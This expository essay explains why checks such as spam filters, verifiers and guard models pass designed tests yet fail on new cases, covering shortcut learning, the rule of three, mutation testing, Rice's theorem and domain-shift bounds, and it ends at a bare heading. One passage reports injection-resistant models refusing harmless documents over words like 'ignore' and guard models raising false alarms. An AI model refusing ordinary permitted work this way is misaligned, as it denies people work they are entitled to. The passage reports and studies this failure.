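# Why a rule-based check can pass its tests and fail on new cases

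## What a check is and how it can pass its tests without solving the problem

A *check* is any procedure that returns a verdict or a score on a case. Examples include spam filters, essay graders, software test suites and guard models, which screen what people send to a chatbot. People write some checks as rules and train others on labelled examples. They test a check before using it, but in many fields checks pass those tests and then fail on cases where the same problem appears in a different form.

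In an invented example, an online shop wants to send refund requests to a separate queue. An employee writes a rule that flags any message containing "refund" or "money back", then makes up 40 messages to test it, with 20 refund requests that use those words and 20 questions about sizes and delivery. The rule classifies all 40 correctly. The shop then takes 100 real messages from its inbox that the employee had not seen while writing the rule, and staff label them by hand.

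| Messages from the inbox | Number | Flagged by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that ask in the listed words | 20 | 20 |
| Requests that ask in other words | 30 | 1 |
| Messages that are not requests | 50 | 6 |

The 30 requests in the second row are worded like "please reverse the charge". The rule caught one of them by luck, because the customer had replied underneath an old shop email whose footer linked to the "refund policy". In all, the rule found 21 of 50 requests. It also wrongly flagged six messages, including "I don't want a refund, I want it repaired".

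### The terms, by way of the refund rule

The rule is a *detector*, a check that flags cases with some property. Its *target property* is that the customer is asking for money back, but it tests whether either of two strings occurs. "I want a refund" is a *covered pattern*, a form of the target property that the builder had in mind. The bare word "refund" is a *surface cue*. It occurs with requests in much of the shop's mail but isn't part of what makes a message a request, so a footer containing the word can set off the rule.

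The 40 made-up messages were *designed tests*: someone who knew the rule wrote them. The 100 from the inbox were *held-out cases*, which played no part in building or tuning it. The perfect score on the designed tests is real evidence that the rule handles its covered patterns and leaves plain questions about sizes alone. It is no evidence at all about "please reverse the charge", because no test contained anything like it. Four hundred more tests by the same author would probably not have helped much. (How far even a large random sample can go is a matter of statistics.)

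A detector makes two kinds of error. A *miss* is a failure to flag a case that has the property, and the rule misses 29 of 50 requests, or 58%. A *false alarm* is a flag on a case that lacks the property, and the rule flags 6 of the other 50 messages, or 12%. Overall accuracy, which combines both kinds of error, is 65 of 100, only 15 more than the 50 that a rule flagging nothing would score on the same messages.

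Many detectors return a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks the cut-off above which a case is flagged. A lower cut-off means fewer misses but more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a cut-off, researchers often report *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random case with the property scores above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The refund rule gives only two scores, so many pairs tie, and each tie counts as half. Pairing each of the 50 requests with each of the 50 other messages gives 2,500 pairs. Only the request is flagged in 924 of them, only the other message is flagged in 174, and 1,402 tie, so the AUROC is (924 + 701) / 2,500 = 0.65, compared with 1 on the designed tests.

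A *verifier* is a check that accepts or rejects a proposed solution to a task. Suppose a shop drafts its replies to customers automatically, and each reply must tell the customer how much money they will receive and when. A verifier that accepts any draft with a currency sign and a date will accept "You paid £40 on 3 May and we cannot help you", which is a *false acceptance*. It will also reject "Forty pounds will reach you tomorrow", which is a *false rejection*.

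These figures depend on the cases as well as the check. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of cases that people built or tested a check on and the mix they later use it on. It can change the results even if the check stays the same. Half of the messages in the shop's sample were requests. If the true share is 5%, 1,000 messages contain 50 requests and 950 others. The rule still finds 21 of the requests, but it also flags 114 of the others, so fewer than one flag in six is correct. The wording of requests can also change. If only 5 of 50 requests used the listed words, the rule would find six or seven requests.

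A *metamorphic test* can expose the fault with less work than labelling 100 messages. It changes a case in a way whose effect on the right verdict is known, then checks whether the rule's verdict shows that effect. The rule fails when "I want a refund" is reworded as "please reverse the charge", because it drops a flag that should stay. It also fails when the message becomes "I don't want a refund, I want it repaired", because it keeps a flag it should drop. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the method to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, who wanted a way to test software where nobody could supply the right answer for each input. The method can produce false alarms. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models and reviewed 937 of the failures by hand, finding that about 62% were genuine. In others, a paraphrase had shifted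 the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable.

A check that still gave correct verdicts after edits of this kind, for all the ways customers ask for refunds, would understand refund requests. For now, "understand" means that the check's verdict matches whether the target property is present, whatever form the property takes. This definition concerns only behaviour, while philosophical accounts of understanding require more. A check can meet it to a greater or lesser degree.

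### Held-out cases from the same source and from a new one

Suppose the employee now reads 500 more messages from the inbox, adds "reverse the charge" and thirty other phrases to the rule, and tests it on 100 new messages from the same inbox. The score will go up, and the gain will be real because the new messages weren't used to write the rule. But they come from the same customers, who buy the same goods and fill in the same contact form. If a travel agency then adopts the rule, its customers may write "cancel the booking and credit my card", which the rule may miss. Like the 100 test messages, the agency's messages are held out, but they also come from a new source.

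The difference matters because a same-source test can miss the fault. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures made the same way. When stars and moons could also appear in each other's corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location and the number of white pixels, which was lower for moons), and testing on more pictures made the same way would not show which one the network had learned.

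Such drops also occur outside toy problems. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) report that a standard classifier trained on tissue slides from three hospitals was right on 95.2% of held-out slides from those hospitals, but on 78.3% of slides from a fourth. Geirhos and colleagues describe an earlier pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

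However, data from a new source can expose a faulty rule only if it differs from the old data in a way that affects the rule's results. Pictures with stars and moons of random size would expose a network that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on location. Similarly, messages from a travel agency would not show the shop that its check depends on the word "refund" if all the agency's customers happened to use that word.

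### Why learned checks have the same fault

A trained model may do better than the refund rule's list of words, but it can also rely on something other than the target property, because training favours whatever predicts the label in the training data. Suppose the shop trains a classifier on last year's messages, and most people who wanted their money back had used a web form that put an order number in the first line. The order number is then an excellent predictor of refund requests until the shop redesigns the form and every message carries one.

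*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines shortcut learning by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the right answer that the core part lacks, but it carries no such information once the model is in use. Shortcut learning occurs when the model relies on the spurious part anyway. The order number fits this definition. The word "refund" is a milder case because it is still somewhat useful in the shop's real mail, where it or "money back" appears in 21 of 50 requests and 6 of 50 other messages.

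Li and colleagues explain why training tends to stop at the cue. If the order number gives the right answer for 90 of every 100 training messages, the model soon gets those 90 right with confidence. Training adjusts a model in proportion to its errors, so those messages now do little to teach it what a request is, and it memorises the other ten. Li and colleagues instead use a classifier that models the whole input under each possible label, so it cannot rely on one convenient feature, and then picks the label that makes the input most likely. On the tissue slides it reached 98.3% at the known hospitals and 90.8% at the new one, which reduced the drop from about 17 points to 7.5.

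Trained safety classifiers can make errors like the one on "I don't want a refund". *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a model of the same name that screens prompts for harm, and lists harmless prompts that the model wrongly flagged over words such as "charge" and "punish". A good share of its other apparent false alarms turned out to be doubtful labels in the benchmark, so a bad held-out score can partly reflect the labels rather than the model. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines models trained to resist prompt injection, meaning text planted to override a model's instructions. One refused a document that began "To ignore whitespace differences in git diff" because of the word "ignore". Further training on harmless security documents changed which cases it got wrong but did not fix the problem. The model then carried out an instruction to "override timeout settings" but refused guidance on how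 to "bypass certificate validation" on a development machine, where a trigger word appeared next to security vocabulary.

The fault is common in learned checks but far from universal. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of injection attacks. Granite's false alarm rate rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. That result alone proves little, because a guard that never flags anything would also raise none, but LLaDA-Guard also did well on held-out benchmarks.

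Finding a cue in the data also doesn't prove that a model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for cues that predicted the label, edited them out of the text while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. Of ten cues, such as a negation in the second sentence, the language model BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six. In film reviews, BERT relied on none of the 13 cues they could test. On toxic comments, BERT's average accuracy was 92.6%, but it fell to 59.0% in its worst group. Each group combined a true label with an identity mentioned in the comment, such as a religion. RoBERTa, the stronger model, had even lower accuracy in its worst group, so it avoided some of the cues BERT used but still relied on others.

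Anyone can read the word list in a written rule and guess what the rule will miss. A trained model has no such list, and its builders may not know which cue it uses until they see a case without that cue.

### Clever Hans

This failure is usually named after Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. Strangers could get correct answers from him even when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out fraud. In September a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, though the commission had not said so.

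The questioners and questions varied in those demonstrations, but the questioner nearly always knew the answer and stood where Hans could see him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed those conditions in tests in October and November 1904, which he published in German in 1907. According to the English edition, *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), he held up cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did. For addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when they knew the sum.

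Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on sight. He was right in 89% of the tests in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of those in which he did not. With an earlier pair, which von Osten had fitted too loosely, it was unclear in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans could see the questioner, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which would suggest that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

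The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the expected number. Pfungst then produced it on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, held still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same outcome. Pfungst's controls are simple, but people still leave them out. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many papers on animal cognition pass review without any guard against unintended cues.

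### MYCIN and the cholera patient

Written rules fail less often because a cue disappears, as it did for Hans, than because a case comes up that the rule writers never provided for. The computer scientist John McCarthy found such a case in MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics. MYCIN recommended treatments and so was not itself a check, but it was built out of rules, each pairing a pattern to match with an action to take. It had also done well in a blind test, though one with only ten cases. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had a physician who did not know the program's methods choose ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members.

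McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, accepted that MYCIN matched the experts when doctors used it as intended. But he called such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually cannot detect when a case falls outside it. He wrote that if MYCIN were told a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline "and nothing else". The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN's rules had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death. The meningitis study tested only the choice of a drug for the organism, whereas cholera patients also need treatment for diarrhoea, which no rule covered.

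McCarthy did not present this as likely to cause harm, adding that the physician will presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treating and look elsewhere for how to do it. He was asked about this after the lecture, in the discussion printed with its closing part, *Common Sense Reasoning*. He said that the doctor is supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was "not clear" whether MYCIN needed any of its own.

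## What theory says a passed test shows

MYCIN did well on meningitis, which its rules covered, but would have done badly on cholera. A rule's performance in use depends on how often each kind of case comes up, and a short formula expresses this relationship exactly.

### The coverage formula

Take all the real cases that have the target property. Let c be the share of them that fit a covered pattern, r the share of those that the check catches, and u the share it catches among the rest. Every case belongs to one group or the other, so the overall catch rate is an average of r and u, weighted by the size of each group:

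field catch rate = c·r + (1 − c)·u

In the shop's inbox, 20 of the 50 refund requests used the listed words, so c = 0.4. The rule caught all of them (r = 1) and one of the other 30 (u = 1/30). The formula gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/30 = 0.42, which matches the 21 out of 50 in the table.

The employee's 20 made-up requests all used listed words, so they estimated only r. The field catch rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because the perfect score puts no limits on c or u. If customers change their wording, c can fall while r and u stay the same, and the old tests will still pass.

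The same reasoning applies to false alarms. None of the made-up questions about sizes and delivery contained a listed word, so the designed tests showed a false alarm rate of zero, when the actual rate was 12%.

Language models that write their own checks have the same problem. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models write verifiers, then ran them on hidden solutions. For one banking task, the verifier's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless lookup that the task allowed. The model's own test solution didn't include the lookup either, so testing the verifier on that solution could not have exposed the gap. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions in the hidden set.

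### The rule of three

A random sample of real cases removes the need to know c and u separately, because covered and uncovered cases appear in it about as often as they do in use. Suppose a check fails on a share p of real cases. The chance that it has no failures in n independent random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This result is called the *rule of three*. If a check has no failures in n random cases, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 cases the limit is 1%, because a check that failed more often than that would have no failures in 300 cases less than 5% of the time.

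In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons, who were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. After 50 operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be nearly 6%.

Showing that a rule's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 test cases without a failure. Only cases that could have revealed the error count toward n. If 5% of the shop's mail consists of refund requests, 300 random messages contain about 15, and a rule that catches all 15 could still miss up to 18% of requests.

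The refund rule passed all 40 of the employee's tests but got 35 of the 100 inbox messages wrong. Had the 40 tests been drawn at random, passing them all would have suggested a failure rate below 7.5%, and a rule that fails 35% of the time would do so only about once in 30 million attempts. But the employee did not draw them at random. Someone who expects refund requests to contain "refund" writes test requests that contain it, so even a large number of such tests will miss the requests the rule gets wrong. Random tests must also be drawn from the kind of messages the rule will handle in use. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, reserves the term "representative" for random testing whose inputs follow the distribution the software will meet in operation.

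### Using the same held-out set twice

The calculation also assumes that nobody has adjusted the rule to fit the sample. Suppose the employee reads the 29 requests that the rule missed, adds their wording to the list and runs the rule on the same 100 messages. The score will be excellent, but the calculation no longer applies because those messages are now designed tests.

A developer who never reads the messages, but sees the score and keeps each change that raises it, also fits the rule to the sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured how misleading the score can then be. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by a coin flip, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. Since the numbers had nothing to do with the labels, no classifier could have a true accuracy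 above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept only the numbers whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in both. It then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier, which had an accuracy of over 63% on both halves. The held-out score was too high because the analyst had used that half to choose the numbers, so the classifier combined 500 correlations that appeared there by chance.

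Before this work, the only safe general approach was to collect a new held-out set after every decision that depended on the old one. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a method for reusing the same held-out set, in which the analyst can access the held-out data only through a program. If the training figure and the held-out figure agree to within a threshold, the program returns the training figure; otherwise, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns very little about the held-out cases. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. In a rerun of the experiment, the reported accuracy could be off by up to four points, but the spurious 63% disappeared. When 20 of the numbers had a weak but real link to the label, the analyst still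 found a good classifier.

Some benchmarks now hide the final cases completely. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents engineering tasks with some cases to test against and others hidden. Every model did worse on the hidden cases, by 18 points on average. Overfitting may explain only part of that gap, since some hidden cases also came from different conditions.

### Why many rules fit the same passes

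A program can pass any finite set of tests by storing the cases and their right answers in a table. It returns the stored answer when it meets one of those cases and "not a refund request" for everything else. In an argument about intelligence, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table of this kind big enough to hold whole conversations. A simpler example is a verifier that accepts only the one reference solution its author had. Yin and colleagues required their test suites to include other valid solutions in order to expose such a verifier.

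The table is one of many rules that pass the shop's tests. Suppose the shop describes each message by ten yes-or-no features, which allows 1,024 different descriptions, and tests 40 of them. A rule that passes can give either answer for each of the other 984, so 2⁹⁸⁴ rules pass, a number with 297 digits. For any untested description, exactly half of those rules return "request". One more test halves the number of rules that pass, but leaves them evenly split on every description still untested. So passing the tests gives no evidence, on its own, about how a rule will handle an untested description. Predicting that requires something more, such as knowledge of how the rule was built or a preference for simple rules.

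The rule of three is consistent with this because it adds such a reason by requiring that the test cases be chosen at random after the rule being tested is finished. A table made from 40 old messages would soon fail on a random sample of new ones.

Knowing what kind of rule it is can help even more. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) considered programs in the language Lisp that only take a list apart and put pieces of it back together, without redundant steps. A single test is enough for these programs. If every item in the input is different, the output shows where each piece came from, so two such programs that agree on that input agree wherever both give a result. Even a million passes can't prove this about an arbitrary program, because it might be a lookup table, which a program of this kind can't be.

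### When a test set is adequate

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that a suitable test can show that a program has no bugs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had claimed in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never their absence". Their theorem concerns the criterion a tester uses to choose test sets, such as "execute every statement at least once". A criterion is *reliable* if the program either passes every test set that meets it or fails every one. It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, some test set that meets the criterion reveals that error.

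If a program passes a test set chosen by a criterion that is both reliable and valid, the program is correct. If it had an error, it would fail some test set that meets the criterion, because the criterion is valid. It would then fail every such set, because the criterion is also reliable. But it passed one of them, so it cannot have an error.

Gargantini's lecture notes, *Testing e verifica del sw*, illustrate the definitions with a function that should double a number but squares it instead. The inputs 0 and 2 don't reveal the mistake, because doubling and squaring them give the same result. The criterion "any selection from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4" is valid because a tester could pick 1 or 3, which reveal the mistake, but it isn't reliable because a tester could pick only 0 and 2. The criterion "include a number that is 3 or more" is both valid and reliable, but a tester would have to know about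 the squaring to see that.

The main difficulty with the theorem is that no computable criterion is guaranteed to be both reliable and valid, which Zhu and colleagues report William Howden showed in 1976. In 1980 Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand added that, for any given program, every criterion has at least one of these properties. If some test set that meets the criterion reveals an error, the criterion is valid for that program. If none does, the program passes them all, and the criterion is reliable. The criterion "Make up requests containing the word refund" was reliable for the shop's rule because the rule passed every time.

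Researchers then turned to criteria that testers could apply, such as the percentage of statements or branches that the tests execute. Goodenough and Gerhart had already shown by example that executing every statement, condition or path is usually not enough. A test with the input 2 executes the squaring function's only statement and passes. Two messages, one that gets a flag and one that doesn't, execute all the code in the refund rule. These criteria measure only how much of the existing code the tests execute, so they can't detect that the refund rule is missing a phrase.

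### Mutation testing

In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) proposed judging a test set by the small faults it can detect. In *mutation testing*, the tester makes copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change. A test set kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different output on the mutant than on the original. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed, excluding any that behave exactly like the original. Each remaining mutant that survives suggests a test to add.

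Suppose a shop accepts a return if `days <= 30 and receipt`, meaning the customer sent the item back within 30 days and enclosed a receipt. The shop has three tests for this rule.

| Version | 10 days, receipt | 45 days, receipt | 10 days, no receipt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: `days <= 30 and receipt` | accept | reject | reject | |
| `days <= 30 or receipt` | accept | accept | accept | killed |
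| `days >= 30 and receipt` | reject | accept | reject | killed |
| `days <= 30` | accept | reject | accept | killed |
| `days < 30 and receipt` | accept | reject | reject | survives |

The score is three out of four. The surviving mutant differs from the original only at exactly 30 days, so a fourth test with 30 days and a receipt would kill it. If the shop counts in whole days, a mutant with `days < 31` would behave the same as the original, and no test could kill it.

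Suppose the shop's policy also allows customers to return faulty goods for up to a year. The employee forgot this, so the rule has no condition for faults, and none of the mutants adds one. The tests still score four out of four, but the rule wrongly rejects faulty items returned after a month but within the year.

Budd and colleagues spell out the method's two assumptions. The *competent programmer hypothesis* is that the program is correct or close to a correct one. The *coupling effect* is that tests which catch simple faults also catch complicated ones, though DeMillo and colleagues claimed this only for "many cases". The return rule violates the first assumption if missing a whole condition counts as a large error.

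Budd and colleagues proved that tests which kill all the simple mutants are sufficient for certain decision tables, which match yes-or-no conditions to actions. The proof requires each rule in the table to lead to a different set of actions. Without that requirement, they found a counterexample with two programs that each read four yes-or-no answers. The first acts when answers 1 and 3 match, and the second acts when answers 2 and 4 match. Eight of the 16 possible inputs kill every simple mutant of the first program, but the two programs give the same output on all eight and differ on the rest. A programmer who wrote the first program when the task called for the second would get a perfect mutation score with those eight tests, but the program would be wrong on half of the possible inputs.

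### Rice's theorem

To leave out mutants that behave like the original, a tester has to identify them, but no method can decide for every pair of programs whether the two behave alike. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that the same difficulty affects nearly any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

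A standard way to see why is to suppose someone has built a tool that decides such a property, say whether a program ever prints the word "refund". For any program A and any input, one can write a new program that runs A on that input with its output suppressed, then prints "refund". The new program prints the word if and only if A finishes. The tool could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes on any given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

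So a check on program behaviour that returns a verdict on every program gets some wrong, though its builders can partly choose which ones. For example, the type checker in a programming language rejects some harmless programs so that it never lets through certain kinds of error. Builders can also let a tool return "don't know", or require programmers to write in a restricted language or supply a proof. Rice remarked that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

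The theorem doesn't establish how often a check will be wrong. The errors could all fall on strange programs that nobody would write. The theorem also doesn't apply to the text of a program, so a simple search can decide whether the code contains the command `print`. But that command is only a surface cue for what the program prints, and refining the search can't make it a perfect check of behaviour for all programs.

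### Problems with a complete rule

For some problems, a rule covers every case. A whole number written in decimal is even exactly when its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, because the rest of the number is a multiple of ten, which is even. This holds even for billion-digit numbers that nobody has tested. Arithmetic proves that c and r in the coverage formula are both 1, so no sample is needed.

Formal proof checking is also like this. Each line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of inference rules, and a checker verifies this line by line. A proof in a new branch of mathematics still has to use the rules on the list, so the checker can handle it too. (Finding out whether a statement has a proof is much harder, and for many formal systems no general procedure can do it.) If a problem is small enough, you can simply test every input. The programs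 with four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible inputs, so running both programs on all 16 shows whether each is correct.

In each of these cases, the target property has an exact definition that a machine can apply directly. Errors are still possible. The code may contain a bug, or someone may give the parity rule an input it wasn't written for, such as "twelve" or "12.5". A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. Refund requests have no such definition, because no list of wordings settles which messages ask for money back.

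### A bound on error after a distribution shift

Where no complete rule exists, the shop may still know its check's error rate on its own mail and want a limit on the error at the travel agency. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive one. They call the place where the check has been tested the source and the new place the target. For any check that belongs to a chosen family, such as all rules that add up weights for the words in a message,

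target error ≤ source error + ½·divergence + λ

The *source error* is the share of the shop's messages that the check gets wrong. The *divergence* measures how differently the rules in the family behave on the two sets of mail. Two rules may disagree on a larger share of one set than of the other, and half the divergence is the largest such gap for any pair of rules in the family. *λ* is the lowest sum of error rates on the two sets that any single rule in the family achieves.

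The proof compares the check with that best joint rule. The check's error at the agency is at most the joint rule's error there plus the share of agency messages on which the two disagree. That share exceeds the share of shop messages on which they disagree by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on a shop message only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share at the shop is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

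The shop can estimate the source error from its own labelled messages. It can estimate the divergence without any labels from the agency, because it can check whether two rules disagree on a message without knowing which is right. Using samples adds a margin that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of messages and is larger for richer families of rules. Finding the largest gap exactly is impractical for most families, so researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two sets of mail apart. If the classifier does badly, the divergence is probably small.

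λ is the term that the shop can't measure, because it depends on the right labels for the agency's mail. Suppose two shops receive identical mail, and one message in five reads "cancel my order". The shop that charges customers when they order treats this as a refund request. The shop that charges on dispatch doesn't, because the customer hasn't paid yet. A rule that is perfect at the first of these shops has a source error of zero, and the divergence is also zero, yet the rule is wrong on 20% of messages at the other. All of that error is in λ, because any rule must misjudge those messages at one shop or the other. Ben-David and colleagues accept this limit and describe their bound as relative to λ and not absolute. They expect λ to be small in the cases that matter, on the assumption that people in both places largely agree about the labels.

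The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If most of the agency's messages mention flights and none of the shop's do, a family that can pick out the word "flight" has a divergence term near 1. The bound then allows an error of nearly 100%, even if the check works well.

Even a better formula would need an assumption. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) includes a proof that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled new data works for every kind of shift. For example, the refund rule flagged 27 of the 100 messages in the inbox sample. Suppose the shop records only whether a message contains a listed word, and next month 15% of messages do. At least two explanations fit that data equally well but imply different accuracies. Requests may have become rarer while requests and other messages are each worded as before. Then requests make up 10%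 of the mail, and the rule is right on 83% of it. Or the wording may have changed while the share of requests among flagged messages, and among unflagged ones, has stayed the same. Then the rule is right on only 63%.

More unlabelled messages would show more precisely what the mail looks like, but many different ways of labelling it would still be possible. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves this for a related problem. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) illustrates the same difficulty with two features that each predict the label in the source data. The unlabelled target data look the same whichever feature still predicts the label there, so the learner can't tell which one to keep.

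Estimates from unlabelled data often work in experiments. But according to *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023), relying on them means assuming that future shifts will resemble those in the experiments. The paper instead assumes that the check's error on the target is probably low if it would be low under every reasonably simple labelling that fits the source data. This is plausible for many tasks, but a shop's policy on cancelled orders may not follow the simplest pattern.

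Using labelled cases from the target avoids the problem. Ben-David and colleagues also work out how much weight to give a few labelled target cases when training on them together with a much larger set from the source. If the agency only wants to test the check, it can label 100 of its own messages, drawn at random and not used for tuning. If the check gets all 100 right, its error rate on that mail is below about 3% with 95% confidence, whatever the value of λ.

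## What it would mean for a check to understand

If a check gets 100 random messages from the travel agency right, it very probably sorts that agency's mail well. Whether it also understands refund requests depends on what understanding is, which philosophers dispute. The working definition so far, that the verdict matches the target property in whatever form it comes, is a version of the *performance view*, on which understanding is reliable performance across a wide enough range of cases. On the *what-if view*, a check has to grasp why a case has the property, and so how the verdict would change if the facts were different. On the *process view*, understanding depends on how the check reaches its verdicts, so two checks could give identical verdicts even though only one of them understands.

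### Reliable performance

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) opposes the performance view but quotes two philosophers who lean towards it. Michael Dummett wrote in 1976 that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could attribute implicit knowledge of the language to it "with as much right as to a human speaker", however different its mechanism. Gilbert Ryle wrote in 1949 that judging whether a performance is intelligent is an inquiry "not into causes" but into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents".

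The view suits a shop, which wants correct sorting and can measure it. But someone has to choose the range of cases, and whether a check counts as understanding can depend on that choice. A long list of phrases might count as understanding one shop's mail but not the travel agency's.

Ananya's *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an experiment by Erik Arakelyan's group on six language models that scored well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The group kept only the sentence pairs that a model had classified correctly, reworded the second sentence, and dropped any rewording that changed the meaning according to the model or human judges. On sentences from outside the training data, the models changed as many as 58% of their decisions after the rewording. These models are now several generations old, but the original benchmark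 could not have revealed the problem in any model, because it contained only one wording of each sentence.

### Answering what-if questions

Suppose a house burns down, and the fire chief tells a young boy that faulty wiring was the cause. The boy believes this but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why. Alison Hills has a similar example about ethics. Suppose eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. Someone could learn this from a reliable authority and still be unable to say whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals kept in better conditions.

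Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, uses both examples to work out what is missing. On his account, people understand why something happened when they grasp how changing one thing would or would not change another. They can then answer what James Woodward calls "What if things were different?" questions. If the boy sees that the house would still be standing had the wires been sound, Grimm credits him with some understanding, though much less than the fire chief has. Similarly, a cook whose eyes water knows to blame the onions, while a chemist can add that any vegetable with the same sulfur compounds would have the same effect. Grimm doesn't want to say that only the chemist understands, because that standard might also exclude the chemist for not knowing the underlying physics, and it would exclude much of what people ordinarily take themselves to understand.

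Grimm also allows for dependence that isn't causal in the usual sense. St Francis, for example, was good because he was benevolent, but his benevolence didn't cause his goodness. We need this extension for checks, because asking for money back makes a message a refund request but doesn't cause it to be one.

On this view, a check that prints "flagged because the customer wants money back" may be no better off than the boy. Even if a check outputs only yes or no, a tester can pose what-if questions by editing the message, as in a metamorphic test. But some what-if questions are about facts outside the message. Whether "cancel my order" is a refund request depends on when the shop charges its customers. An employee who understands this can say what would happen if the shop changed its billing, while a check with a perfect record at that shop may not take billing into account.

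Researchers have asked language models questions of this kind by changing a familiar rule. In one test that Ananya reports, GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62, first in ordinary numbers and then in base 9, where the answer is 100. It scored above chance on both versions but far better on the ordinary one. Many people would also do worse in base 9, so the gap alone doesn't show that GPT-4 failed to understand addition.

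According to Sullivan's *Understanding*, epistemologists largely agree that understanding why something is so involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. Many infer that understanding is a kind of know-how. Sullivan disagrees because she thinks people use the same abilities when they simply know a fact. A tester could ask the same what-if questions whichever side is right.

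### Block's argument that the process matters

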